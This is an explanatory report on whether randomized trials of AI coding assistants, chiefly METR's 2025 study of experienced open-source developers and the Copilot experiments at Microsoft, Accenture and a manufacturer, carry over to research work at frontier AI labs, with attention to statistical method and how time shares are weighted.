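# Whether randomized trials of AI coding assistance transfer to frontier-lab research work

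## What transfer from a trial to a research lab requires

AI coding tools write, complete and correct code on a programmer's instructions. Researchers measure how these tools affect programmers by running randomized trials, in which they assign people or tasks by chance to work with or without AI, so that they can attribute the difference in results to AI. The people or tasks assigned to work without AI are the control group. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A trial's result transfers to these labs if the effect it measured also holds for their programmers. Methodologists call this external validity.

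The evidence so far conflicts. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, while developers in company experiments completed about 26% more tasks with an AI assistant. Staff at frontier labs report far larger gains. In a March 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, the median answer was four times the output. Kwa (2026), of the research organisation METR, cites this figure but warns readers to discount it.

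Some people take such reports as a reason to expect transformative AI soon. If AI makes the people who build AI much more productive, the next model arrives sooner and helps them more, which speeds up the one after it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tentatively calculates that this loop would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of model capability, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on the gains that AI engineers report, it puts the actual figure at around 9% since the appearance of coding agents (AI systems that edit files, run commands and correct their own work over many steps), and rising recently. If the engineers overstate their gains, the 9% is too high. Even a real gain might not speed up progress, because labs may need more automation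 just to keep up their present pace, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

### What randomization secures

Programmers who are free to choose will give AI the tasks it does well and keep the awkward ones, so comparing the two sets of tasks would make the tool look better than it is. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the tasks or people in one group differ systematically from those in the other, or from those a study leaves out. Becker and colleagues dealt with it by having each developer list real tasks and forecast how long each would take before a simulated coin flip decided which tasks allowed AI. This splits hard tasks roughly equally between the two groups and leaves AI as the only systematic difference.

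Randomization gives a sound estimate for the people, tasks and tools in a trial, but not for others. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes external validity as whether a causal relationship holds when the persons, settings, treatments or outcomes change, and notes that a result may inform expectations about one population in one context but not another. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners, one of whom had studied AI in legal work using law students because practising lawyers cost too much to recruit. Randomizing the students gives a sound estimate for them, but applying it to law firm partners requires other knowledge about both groups.

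The control group needs the same care, because people in it always have some tools. Another practitioner pointed out that before GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as a person types, programmers already had editors that completed words for them. Becker and colleagues barred generative AI from the control tasks but allowed search engines, including those that use AI behind the scenes. Such a trial measures the gap between two sets of tools. That gap narrows if people in the control group quietly use the barred tools, a risk the practitioners also raised.

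### A week in a research lab

Most people who build models at a frontier lab organize their work around experiments. In *Dopamine cycles in AI research*, the AI researcher Wei describes a daily loop of deciding what to test, writing the code, paying for the computing power to run it, and seeing whether the result matches the guess. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and sorted the work they described into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work.

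Over a week, a researcher might suspect that a change to a model's architecture or training data will help, and choose an experiment to test it. Her prototype fails, and she spends hours reproducing the error and tracing its cause. Then she requests a share of the lab's computers, submits the run, and checks the logs for a stalled machine or a training curve going the wrong way. When the results arrive, she has to judge whether they support the idea or come from a bug, often by reading individual model outputs. She writes up her findings for colleagues, who argue about what to run next.

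These activities take very different amounts of time, and the time an activity takes is a poor guide to its importance. Owen's interviewees described coding and monitoring runs as time-consuming, while high-level planning took little dedicated time but was crucial to a project's success. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* said that coding time is the main resource that small experiments require. For other work, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to ambiguous goals and the long time it takes to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model.

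Applying a trial's result to a lab researcher's week requires a more detailed list of tasks than "coding" and "everything else". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a first attempt, named after the database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. It divides the work of a frontier lab into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and Epoch staff rated each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). It does not include how many hours researchers spend on each task. Owen called measuring this a natural next step in 2024, but in July 2026 Kwa still had to assume that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, because that was roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable.

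### Turning time into speed

Studies report their results in units that are easy to confuse. Becker and colleagues use the percentage change in completion time with AI, so +19% means tasks took 19% longer and −20% means they took 20% less time. Relative speed is one divided by one plus this change, so taking 19% longer means working at 1 ÷ 1.19, or about 0.84 times the speed without AI.

| Result as stated | Time per task, without AI = 1 | Speed, without AI = 1 |
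|---|---|---|
| 19% more time | 1.19 | 0.84 |
| 24% less time | 0.76 | 1.32 |
| 26% more tasks in the same hours | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Four times the output in the same hours | 0.25 | 4.00 |

Developers in the 2025 trial had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time. A 26% gain in tasks completed is a saving of about 21% per task, assuming tasks are the same size before and after. Equal percentage changes in time also have unequal effects on speed. Taking 50% less time doubles a person's speed, while taking 50% more reduces it by only a third.

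### The rule for transfer

The effect of AI on a lab's work is the effect on each kind of work, weighted by that work's share of lab time. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, model a person who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks, and their notation serves to write the rule down. Let $x_j$ be the number of tasks of kind $j$ that the person does, $t_j$ the hours each takes without AI, and $t'_j$ the hours each takes with it. Then

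$$\frac{\sum_j x_j t'_j}{\sum_j x_j t_j} - 1 \;=\; \sum_j s_j\left(\frac{t'_j}{t_j} - 1\right), \qquad s_j = \frac{x_j t_j}{\sum_k x_k t_k}$$

where $s_j$ is the share of the week that work of kind $j$ took before AI.

Suppose a lab's programmers spend 40% of their time on code they know well and 60% on new code, and AI changes completion time by +19% on the familiar code and −30% on the new. Weighting each change by its share of time gives 0.4 × 19 − 0.6 × 30, or about −10%. Work that took 40 hours now takes just under 36, so the programmers are about 1.12 times as fast. Averaging the two speeds (0.84 and 1.43) with the same weights would wrongly give 1.19, so the changes in time have to be weighted before they are converted to a speed.

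The shares must also come from the week as it was before AI. In the example, familiar code takes up 53% of the shortened week, and using that share would give −4% instead of the true −10%. The division of time does shift in this way at labs. Anthropic has said that as its model Claude wrote more of the code, human review became the constraint. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this as a textbook case of Amdahl's law, in which speeding up one part of a process leaves the next slowest part to set the pace.

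The share of time spent coding also limits the total speedup. If coding takes half the week and AI doesn't help with the other half, even instant coding would only double the speed of the work people already did. A report of four times the output, if accurate, therefore means either that AI speeds up much besides coding or that people are measuring something else, such as projects they would never have attempted by hand. Kwa leans towards the first explanation of the survey.

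The rule fails when the lab does a kind of work that the trial didn't sample. The 2025 trial covered programming tasks that took two hours on average, so it provides no evidence about choosing an experiment or interpreting a result. Leaving the entries for such work at zero is also a guess. Suppose the invented −10% applies to half the week, and the effect on the other half could be anywhere from +10% to −30%. The effect on the whole week could then be anywhere from zero to about −20%, depending on the effect on the unsampled half.

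Evidence can appear to cover a whole category of work when it covers only some of the tasks in it. METR (2026) raises this problem with an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory, who found that Claude cut the time for the tasks people brought to it by 80% and applied that saving to whole categories of office work. People bring Claude the tasks it is good at. Translating a paragraph may go five times faster while the rest of a translator's work barely changes. Asking lab staff about each kind of work separately would help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies survey their researchers on speed-up and hours saved for coding, experiments, literature review, data analysis, writing and checking AI output.

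The calculation also fails if the lab uses a different tool, because each effect in the sum was measured with a particular AI system. Developers in the 2025 trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor, and Becker and colleagues warned that their result did not rule out a speedup from later models for the same people on the same projects. A better tool may not improve every kind of work by the same factor, so multiplying an old trial's result by a single number can't bring it up to date.

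The last mistake is to mix measures of output. Becker and colleagues timed tasks that the developers had defined in advance. Earlier experiments in companies counted outputs such as lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase that a colleague reviews before they are merged). With AI, a programmer may write longer code for the same function or split one change into three, which raises the count without any more work getting done.

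Even when work is counted honestly, the measured speedup depends on which day's work is compared. METR gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day on four documents and four hours on four pull requests, until AI halves the time each pull request takes. Her old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, so she is 1.33 times as fast. If she keeps working eight hours, she finishes four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken twelve hours before, so by this measure she is 1.5 times as fast.

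## The 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced developers

Some earlier trials of AI coding tools gave programmers artificial exercises. Becker and colleagues wanted to time real work, so they recruited open-source maintainers and had them work through their own lists of things to fix and build. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 of these tasks.

### Developers, tasks and tools

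The team looked for developers through professional contacts, Reddit forums and GitHub. Of the 51 people who filled in a first survey, about 20 had contributed enough to their project and had time to take part. Several left early, and the team discarded the work of three people, two because their projects paused development and one for widespread cheating.

The remaining 16 developers typically had more than ten years of software engineering experience and had worked on their project for five years on average. The projects included scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. Two others resemble a frontier lab's own software: GPT-NeoX, a library for training large language models, and Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for running them. These two accounted for 12 of the 246 tasks, too few to estimate an effect for that kind of work.

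Each developer listed "issues", the bug reports, feature requests and other work items that open-source projects use to coordinate. For each issue, the developer wrote a description, forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and rated how familiar that kind of task was. The researchers asked developers to split anything longer than two hours, so the tasks were somewhat shorter than their usual work.

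When the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. The team gave them Cursor Pro, a code editor with an AI chat window and a coding agent. In a half-hour call, each developer had to show that they could prompt the agent, accept its changes and undo them. Developers used the agent on 55% of the tasks that allowed AI and the chat on 48%. In the screen recordings the team analysed, they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 59% of these tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 23%.

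The developers earned $150 an hour for work they would have wanted to do anyway. Becker and colleagues considered paying a bonus for each finished task, but expected it to tempt people to split tasks up or lower their standards. Hourly pay avoids both problems but doesn't reward speed, with or without AI.

### Timing a task

Developers worked on their tasks in any order they chose and usually recorded their screens. When a change was ready, they submitted a pull request and made any corrections the reviewer requested until the project could accept the code.

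For each task, the developers reported the hours they worked up to the pull request and the hours they spent on corrections after review. The trial's outcome is the sum of the two. It includes only active work, so a three-day wait for a reviewer adds nothing.

Counting the corrections matters because AI could otherwise make a developer look fast by producing poor code that needs repair later. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's released data, reports that corrections averaged 14.9 minutes per task with AI and 9.7 minutes without, on the 230 tasks where developers recorded them. Becker and colleagues found the difference statistically insignificant, and five minutes is a small part of tasks that averaged two hours. For 27 tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the study, the team used the average correction time of the same group.

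### From a raw gap of 34% to an adjusted gap of 19%

Developers finished 136 tasks with AI and 110 without. The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, more than the headline figure of 19%.

The tasks randomly assigned to the AI group were slightly harder. Developers had forecast that, without AI, these tasks would take 116 minutes on average and the control tasks 106. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it makes AI look worse than it was in a raw comparison of completion times. For example, if a one-hour control task takes an hour and a two-hour AI task takes 2 hours 20 minutes, the AI task takes 133% longer than the control task but only about 17% longer than its forecast.

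Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression. For each task $i$ they took the completion time $T_i$, a marker $\mathrm{AI}_i$ that equals one if the coin allowed AI and zero if it didn't, and the developer's forecast of the time without AI, $\widehat{T}_i$. They then fitted

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log \widehat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the baseline, $\delta$ describes how actual time rises with forecast time, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect of AI on tasks with the same forecast. Because the model uses logarithms, $e^{\beta} - 1$ converts $\beta$ to a percentage change, so a $\beta$ of about 0.174 means a 19% increase in actual time.

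The forecasts are useful here even though developers were wrong about how much AI would help them. Forecast and actual times had a correlation of 0.59 on the control tasks, so tasks that developers expected to be long usually were. Developers also made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the result couldn't have influenced the forecasts.

Using logarithms also affects the result. Averaging them gives every task the same weight, so doubling the time for a ten-minute fix counts as much as doubling it for a four-hour job. Averaging raw times gives longer jobs more weight. *Counting the Bandages* shows that the same 246 tasks support both "19% slower" and "24% more hours", and argues that a headline should name the summary statistic it uses. The two figures would agree if AI lengthened every task by the same proportion. The gap may mean that AI slowed longer tasks by a larger proportion,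 although in a sample this small it could be noise.

The 24% figure is a better starting point for a research lab than the 19% figure, because the rule for transfer adds up hours across a week's work and the 19% describes the typical task regardless of its length.

### How firm the result is

METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of +2% to +39% around the 19% increase in completion time. This means developers with AI worked at between 0.72 and 0.98 times their pace without it. The lower end of the interval is close to no effect, and the interval depends on how one counts the evidence.

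The trial's 246 tasks came from only 16 developers, one of whom contributed 28 tasks and another two. If the first happens to work badly with AI, those 28 tasks are closer to one piece of evidence than to 28. Grouping the tasks by developer can account for this, and often widens the confidence interval. Becker and colleagues left their main interval ungrouped because they randomized tasks, not developers, and hadn't drawn the developers at random from a larger population. They also tried several grouped versions, most of which gave similar intervals. One that repeatedly resampled developers and then their tasks gave a somewhat wider interval.

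*Counting the Bandages* uses the jackknife-t, a stricter method for small numbers of people that recalculates the estimate with each developer left out in turn. The resulting interval just includes zero.

The original interval is reasonable for judging whether AI slowed these 16 developers on these tasks, because the only uncertainty then comes from the random assignment. Applying the result to other people, including researchers at a frontier lab, requires the wider interval, which also allows for the chance that 16 different developers would have responded differently. Even the wider interval barely reaches zero, far from the 24% time saving the developers had forecast.

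METR (2025) made a similar distinction in a post about how it presented the study. It was confident that it had measured a real slowdown in this setting, but considered that result less statistically robust than the finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

When the effect is estimated separately for each developer, 75% were slower with AI. The share of tasks that AI slowed is much less certain, because each task was done only once, either with AI or without it. *Counting the Bandages* calculates that the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 2.6% to 82.1% of the tasks. The same average slowdown could mean that AI slowed nearly every task a little, or that it sped up most tasks and went badly wrong on a few. In the second case, developers who learned to abandon those few early could come out ahead.

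### Where the time went

To find out what developers did with their time, the team had people label each stretch of 128 of the screen recordings with one of 27 activities, to within about ten seconds. These recordings totaled 143 hours, 29% of the time developers spent on the trial's tasks. The team then removed recordings that showed cheating, that were broken for more than a tenth of their length, or whose length differed by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported. That left 74 recordings, 44 of them from tasks that allowed AI, totaling 84 hours.

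With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They were also idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

If tasks take 19% longer with AI, the extra time is about 16% of the total. Reviewing, cleaning up and waiting account for 13% before counting time spent on prompts, so AI would have had to save a good deal of typing and searching to break even. The comparison is rough because the labelled hours may not represent the rest. The labellers started with the shortest recordings, and many developers didn't record the small corrections they made after a review.

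Idle time is the hardest category to interpret, because a developer whose screen is still could be thinking or taking a break. One participant described taking such breaks in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. While a prompt was running, this developer would look at social media and stay there much longer than the prompt took. The developer said this was a long-standing habit, but that it happened much less during the study because they were more conscientious. If others behaved the same way, the trial may understate how much time people lose to waiting in ordinary work.

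### Twenty possible causes

The developers were free to work without AI, but they apparently didn't notice that it was slowing them down. They estimated afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time. Becker and colleagues point out that one might have expected no slowdown, since people would stop using AI once they noticed it was making them slower.

In the first version of the paper, Becker and colleagues examined 20 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown. They compared subsets of the tasks, interviewed the developers, read their notes and studied the recordings, then grouped the features by how well the evidence supported each as a cause.

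| Evidence | Possible causes of the slowdown |
|---|---|
| Supports it (5) | Developers expected too much of AI; they knew their code very well; the projects were large and complex; AI output was unreliable; AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project |
| Unclear (9) | Overuse of AI because of the experiment; unrepresentative tasks; AI leading developers to do more than the task required; the order of work; a preference for easier work over faster work; weak first drafts; lack of skill with the tools; waiting for AI; failure to get the best out of the models |
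| Counts against it (6) | An unfamiliar code editor; cheating or leaving AI unused; unfinished tasks; a faulty measure of time; a faulty statistical method; outdated models |

A revised version of the paper added a tenth unclear cause, bringing the total number of causes to 21. People who rely heavily on AI may have declined to join a study that would bar them from using it for half of their tasks.

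Among the supported causes of the slowdown, unreliable output is most closely tied to the AI systems of the time. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of them said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One reported wasting at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding everything and doing it by hand. Even rejected suggestions can take up time, because developers have to read or test the code first.

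Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single item in the list. The trial was barely large enough to measure one overall effect, and splitting its 246 tasks by experience, familiarity or habit leaves small groups with very uncertain estimates. If no real effects exist, the chance that at least one of 20 independent comparisons will look significant at the usual 5% threshold is 64%. The estimate for developers with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor fell from a speedup of roughly 25% to about zero when one person corrected a survey answer.

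The researchers often asked pointed questions in the interviews to test their early hunches, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the answers. The list is best used as hypotheses about where the result would and wouldn't carry over. The supported causes describe the developers, their projects and the AI of early 2025, and a lab could differ from the trial in each of these.

### Checks for faults in the experiment

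Some of the listed causes would make the slowdown an artifact of the experiment. Becker and colleagues tested several of these by recalculating the result under different assumptions or with some data removed.

| What changes in the analysis | Extra time with AI |
|---|---|
| Nothing (main estimate) | 19% |
| Leave out 25 early tasks that the team randomized by another method | 20% |
| Keep only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | 24% |
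| Keep only tasks with usable recordings, with reported times | 24% |
| The same tasks, timed by the length of the recording | 25% |
| Keep only developers who finished all their control tasks | 42% |
| Keep only developers who finished all their tasks | 21% |
| Charge an hour of corrections to one group's unreviewed tasks and none to the other's | 14% or 23%, depending on the group |

All eight versions show a slowdown, but they draw on the same 16 people, so they are much weaker support than eight separate studies would be. The sample is small enough that removing the three developers who left control tasks unfinished more than doubles the estimate, to 42%.

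The most obvious worry is that developers reported their own times, and could have misremembered or reported less time for work they enjoyed. The recordings largely resolve this, because the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% by the developers' own figures for the same tasks. This check misses tasks that developers forgot to record, but forgetting could create a false slowdown only if it were more common in one group than the other.

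Unfinished tasks could bias the result if developers gave up on hard tasks more readily without AI, leaving the control group with the easy ones. Three developers left seven control tasks unfinished, and four left six tasks with AI unfinished. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because they were too hard. These 37 tasks make up about 13% of the tasks on the lists. When asked about the 24 dropped tasks, developers said the ban on AI had not affected their decisions, and the team reached the same conclusion after reviewing the tasks. This is weaker than a statistical check because it relies on people knowing why they gave up.

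Developers chose the order of their tasks knowing which ones allowed AI. If they did the tasks without AI in the morning and saved the AI tasks for when they were tired, AI would look slower than it is. Nobody reported doing this, but the researchers didn't see the developers' whole working day and say they can't rule it out. The tasks may also have affected one another, because a developer who fixes one bug by hand learns something about that part of the code, which could speed up the next task whether or not it allows AI.

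The developers also knew they were in an experiment about AI, and several said this led them to use it when it wasn't productive. The team asked them whether they had used AI as normal, experimented with it, or used it as much as possible. The slowdown was larger in the last two groups, but Becker and colleagues judged the difference too unclear to support a conclusion. If overuse did contribute, the experiment itself caused part of the 19% slowdown, and a lab whose staff use AI only when they want to would not see that part.

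The 19% slowdown probably understates how much using AI slowed developers. They used AI in 3 of 54 labelled recordings of control tasks, at least once by accident, and used none on 16.4% of the recorded tasks that allowed it. The 19% therefore measures the effect of allowing AI, including on tasks where developers didn't use it. If allowing AI made no difference to those tasks, the slowdown on the rest would be nearer 23%.

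Developers may also have done more work when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on those tasks, although the difference wasn't statistically significant and longer code often does no more than shorter code. One developer said he polished the project's tooling more than he would have by hand. If extra work were the main cause of the slowdown, developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks should have been slowed down most, but they were slowed down less than the others. Because developers judged the size of their own tasks, this comparison doesn't settle whether some of the extra time went into extra work.

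### What the authors do not claim

METR considered presenting the result as "Developers Overestimate Speedup", partly because it worried that readers would take a slowdown to mean that AI tools aren't useful in general. It decided that this framing would understate a real effect, and instead added details about the developers and their projects to the title and subtitle of its main chart.

Becker and colleagues say their evidence doesn't show that AI fails to speed up most software developers, because they don't consider the developers or projects they studied representative of most software work. Their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects and in unfamiliar code.

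The paper also leaves open whether the same tools could do better in the same setting. Cursor generates relatively little text from the underlying model for each request, and the paper suggests that better prompting, or training a model on a particular project, might have produced a speedup. Developers with much more practice with the tools might also have gained. Some of the 16 developers seem to have been faster with AI, and AI did not slow developers on the tasks where they had forecast the largest time savings.

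Their caution about later models rested partly on early tests of fully autonomous agents. Agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already write the core of a solution to many of the issues in several of the trial's projects. But they typically left out documentation and important tests, or broke the project's style rules, so reviewers would not have accepted the work.

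## Company experiments in which developers produced more

The company experiments began more than two years before the 2025 trial and tested a simpler tool, GitHub Copilot, which was then an autocomplete assistant. Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large American electronics manufacturer gave it to randomly chosen developers in 2022 and 2023. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed the records of 4,867 developers and estimated that those who used Copilot completed about 26% more pull requests a week. They first circulated the paper in 2024 and later published it in *Management Science*. Two of the six authors work at Microsoft, which owns Copilot.

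### Three trials of Copilot

The companies ran these experiments to decide how widely to adopt Copilot, and shared the data with the researchers afterwards. One of the researchers, Peng (2024), entered the trials in a public registry in October 2024, after all three had ended. Registering them in advance would have committed the researchers to an outcome and a method before they saw the data.

Microsoft's experiment started first, in September 2022, with 1,746 developers, mostly in the United States. Microsoft randomized 616 of them individually and the other 1,130 in teams of about six. Developers assigned to the treatment group received an email inviting them to sign up for Copilot, but no instructions about how to work.

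Accenture began its experiment in late July 2023 with 320 developers in Southeast Asia. It randomized them individually and assigned 61% to receive access to the AI assistant. Accenture did more than Microsoft to promote use. It offered an online training session, and managers encouraged their teams to try the tool.

The unnamed manufacturer had the largest group, 3,054 developers in 432 teams. It invited everyone within six weeks in September and October 2023 but randomized the order in which teams received access. The teams still waiting served as the control group.

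All three companies track code on GitHub, so the researchers could count each developer's weekly pull requests. They argue that company conventions keep the size of a pull request fairly stable, though AI itself might change it. Before the trials, developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week at Microsoft, 0.73 at the manufacturer and 0.13 at Accenture, where each change alters a client's live software and must pass several stages of review. In most weeks, most developers submitted none, so a few busy or quiet weeks can move the averages a lot.

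Because the starting points were low, the percentage gains also represent few extra pull requests. The estimated gain of 27% at Microsoft is about one extra pull request per developer per month, and the estimated gain of 18% at Accenture is about one per developer every ten months.

### From offering the tool to using it

Two weeks into the Microsoft trial, only 8.5% of the developers with access to Copilot had signed up. Microsoft sent two reminders in February 2023, and uptake rose to 42.5% within two weeks. By then ChatGPT had made AI tools famous, and developers in the control group were asking for Copilot too. Microsoft gave them access in April and ended the trial earlier than planned, so the two groups differed substantially in their use of Copilot for only a few weeks.

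Comparing people who used Copilot with people who didn't would bring back the selection effect that randomization removes, because keen or busy developers may be likelier to sign up. Comparing everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't is fair, but it mixes the users with the many people who never opened the tool. Cui and colleagues get from the second comparison to the effect of using Copilot with an instrumental variable, a factor that changes whether people use the tool and affects their output in no other way. Here it is the random offer. If the offer works only through use, the extra users must account for the whole difference in output between the groups, so

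$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{Y_{\text{offer}} - Y_{\text{control}}}{A_{\text{offer}} - A_{\text{control}}}$$

where $Y$ is a group's average output and $A$ is the share of the group that has used Copilot.

In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers offered the AI assistant made 3.9% more pull requests than the control group. Cui and colleagues estimate that using it raised pull requests by 22.2% over the same weeks. Together, these figures imply that uptake averaged about 18 percentage points higher in the group offered the assistant. At Accenture, where uptake was much faster, the offer raised pull requests by 9.4% and use raised them by 18.7%.

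The division also increases the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary if chance had assigned different people to each group. At Microsoft it grows from 3.8 points for the effect of the offer to 22.0 points for the effect of use, and neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. For Microsoft and Accenture together, the offer raised output by 4.7%, with a standard error of 3.6.

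To reduce the standard error, Cui and colleagues kept the weeks after the control groups had gained access. Uptake was still higher among developers who had received the earlier offer (76% against 64% at Microsoft in January 2024), so those weeks contain some information about the effect of use. They gave more weight to weeks in which the groups differed more in uptake, and this method produced their main results. At Microsoft, it cut the standard error from 22.0 to 12.9 points and raised the estimate from 22.2% to 27.4%.

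The adjusted figure applies to developers who tried Copilot because of the offer. It overstates what others would gain if the people who responded to the emails were those with the most to gain, but it might understate it if they were people who had time to read emails and wrote little code. Developers also count as users from the first time they try Copilot, even if they stop using it a week later, which lowers the estimate if those who quit gained nothing. The assumption that the offer affects output only through Copilot use is easy to accept for an email, but less so at Accenture, where managers were urging their teams to take part.

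Nearly everyone at a frontier lab already uses AI, so the effect of using it is more relevant there than the effect of being allowed to use it. In the 2025 trial, allowing AI led to a 19% slowdown. The same adjustment raises this to the 23% given earlier for tasks on which developers used AI.

### How firm the 26% is

| Company | Developers analysed | Increase in pull requests from using Copilot | Standard error (points) | Weight in pooled figure |
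|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27.4% | 12.9 | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | 17.9% | 18.7 | 30% |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | 54.0% | 42.6 | 6% |
| All three | 4,867 | 26.1% | 10.3 | 100% |

The pooled figure of 26.08% is an average of the three estimates, each weighted by the inverse of its squared standard error, so more precise trials count for more, as the last column shows. The manufacturer supplied more than 60% of the developers but has about 6% of the weight in the average, because its teams differed in access for only a few weeks. Calling this a trial of nearly 5,000 developers therefore makes the result sound firmer than it is, since most of the evidence comes from about 1,500 people at Microsoft.

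A standard error of 10.3 percentage points gives a 95% confidence interval from about +6% to +46%. The separate intervals for Accenture and the manufacturer include zero.

Published results for Microsoft and Accenture differ. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites an earlier paper by Cui and others for gains from access to Copilot of 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture. The Accenture range is close to the later estimate of the effect of being offered Copilot (9.4%), while the Microsoft range falls between the later estimates of the effects of being offered it (3.9%) and using it (27.4%). If both papers rest on the same two trials, the later paper's higher figures reflect a different analysis or longer records, and don't show that Copilot improved. The third company explains little of the rise, since the pooled figure would be about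 24% without it.

Accenture also ran an earlier trial, starting in April 2023. That month it announced 19,000 layoffs, which included 42% of the participating developers, and it abandoned the experiment. Cui and colleagues analysed the 204 who stayed, although there are no records of which control-group members used Copilot before October. Copilot users had an estimated 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Cui and colleagues left the trial out of their main result because of the missing records, which is defensible, but they also report that including it lowers the overall estimate to 21.3% and the bottom of its interval to about +2%.

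The three companies' estimates of 18%, 27% and 54% may differ only by chance. The standard errors are so large that three trials of an identical effect would often produce estimates this far apart. The paper suggests reasons for a real difference, such as that Accenture's developers may use rarer programming languages that Copilot handles less well, and that the tool probably improved between the first trial and the last. But the data can't show whether Copilot helped more at one company than another, so they give little indication of how much results would vary at a fourth company such as a frontier lab.

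Other measures of output agree only roughly. Users made 13.6% more commits (saved changes to the code), an increase that could be due to chance, and 38.4% more builds, in which the computer compiles the code into a working program. More builds could mean more finished work, or more rounds of accepting a suggestion and checking whether it runs. Results from Accenture give some support to the second explanation, because the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. At Microsoft that share didn't fall noticeably, and reviewers approved a larger share of the code. The gains also seemed larger among junior and recently hired developers, though that difference was uncertain.

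Cui and colleagues also estimated what a company would have found without randomizing. They compared each developer's output before and after first using Copilot, relative to other developers' output in the same weeks.

| Company | Estimate from the random offer | Estimate from comparing users over time |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27.4% | 7.6% |
| Accenture | 17.9% | 52.7% |
| Manufacturer | 54.0% | 1.7% |
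| All three | 26.1% | 6.2% |

The second method uses much more of the data, so its errors are smaller (1.7 points for the pooled figure), but it assumes that users and non-users would have followed the same trend without Copilot. The authors consider the first method more credible. Still, 6.2% lies just inside the interval around the 26% estimate, so the true average could be nearer the lower number. Which method gives the higher estimate also varies by company, so it is hard to correct a non-randomized estimate from another company by a standard amount.

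### Trials that set everyone the same task

Pull requests vary in size, so counting them is an imprecise measure of output. Some researchers avoided this problem by timing every programmer on the same task, but this meant studying work the programmers had not chosen themselves.

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, recruited 95 freelancers through the hiring site Upwork in May and June 2022. Most were from India and Pakistan. They had to write a small server in JavaScript, a program that receives a request for a web page and returns the right file. Participants were told it was a toy, and they could see the twelve tests that determined when it was finished. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

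Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a saving of 55.8%. The paper describes this as "55.8% faster", but the Copilot group was 2.26 times as fast. The 95% confidence interval for the saving is 21% to 89%. The averages include only the 35 people in each group who finished, out of 45 with Copilot and 50 without. If those who didn't finish were the slowest, the trial may slightly understate the gain, because more of them were in the control group. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, and they did not assess code quality beyond the twelve tests.

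Participants underestimated Copilot's effect, guessing on average that it would make them, or had made them, 35% more productive. The control group's average guess was the same after watching a one-minute video, so the guesses may have depended more on the demonstration than on experience with the tool. Developers in the 2025 trial guessed too high.

A small new program with a familiar solution is close to the best case for an autocomplete assistant. Google's engineers began from this task and looked for one more like their daily work. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from the summer of 2024 in which 96 of the company's software engineers were asked to add a service that logs messages from an invented product. They had to edit ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar code, update the tests and get them all to pass. The trial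 covered three AI features of Google's own code editor, which completed code, adjusted pasted code to fit its surroundings, and edited a passage in response to a written request. All the engineers received training in these features before a random draw decided who would use them.

The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes for those without. The difference is statistically significant on a logarithmic scale. But by chance, more of the AI group coded for at least five hours a day (44% against 28%), and such people finished faster with or without AI. After adjusting for coding hours and seniority, Paradis and colleagues estimate that engineers with AI took 21% less time, with an interval from 40% less to 3% more, which is not significant at the usual threshold.

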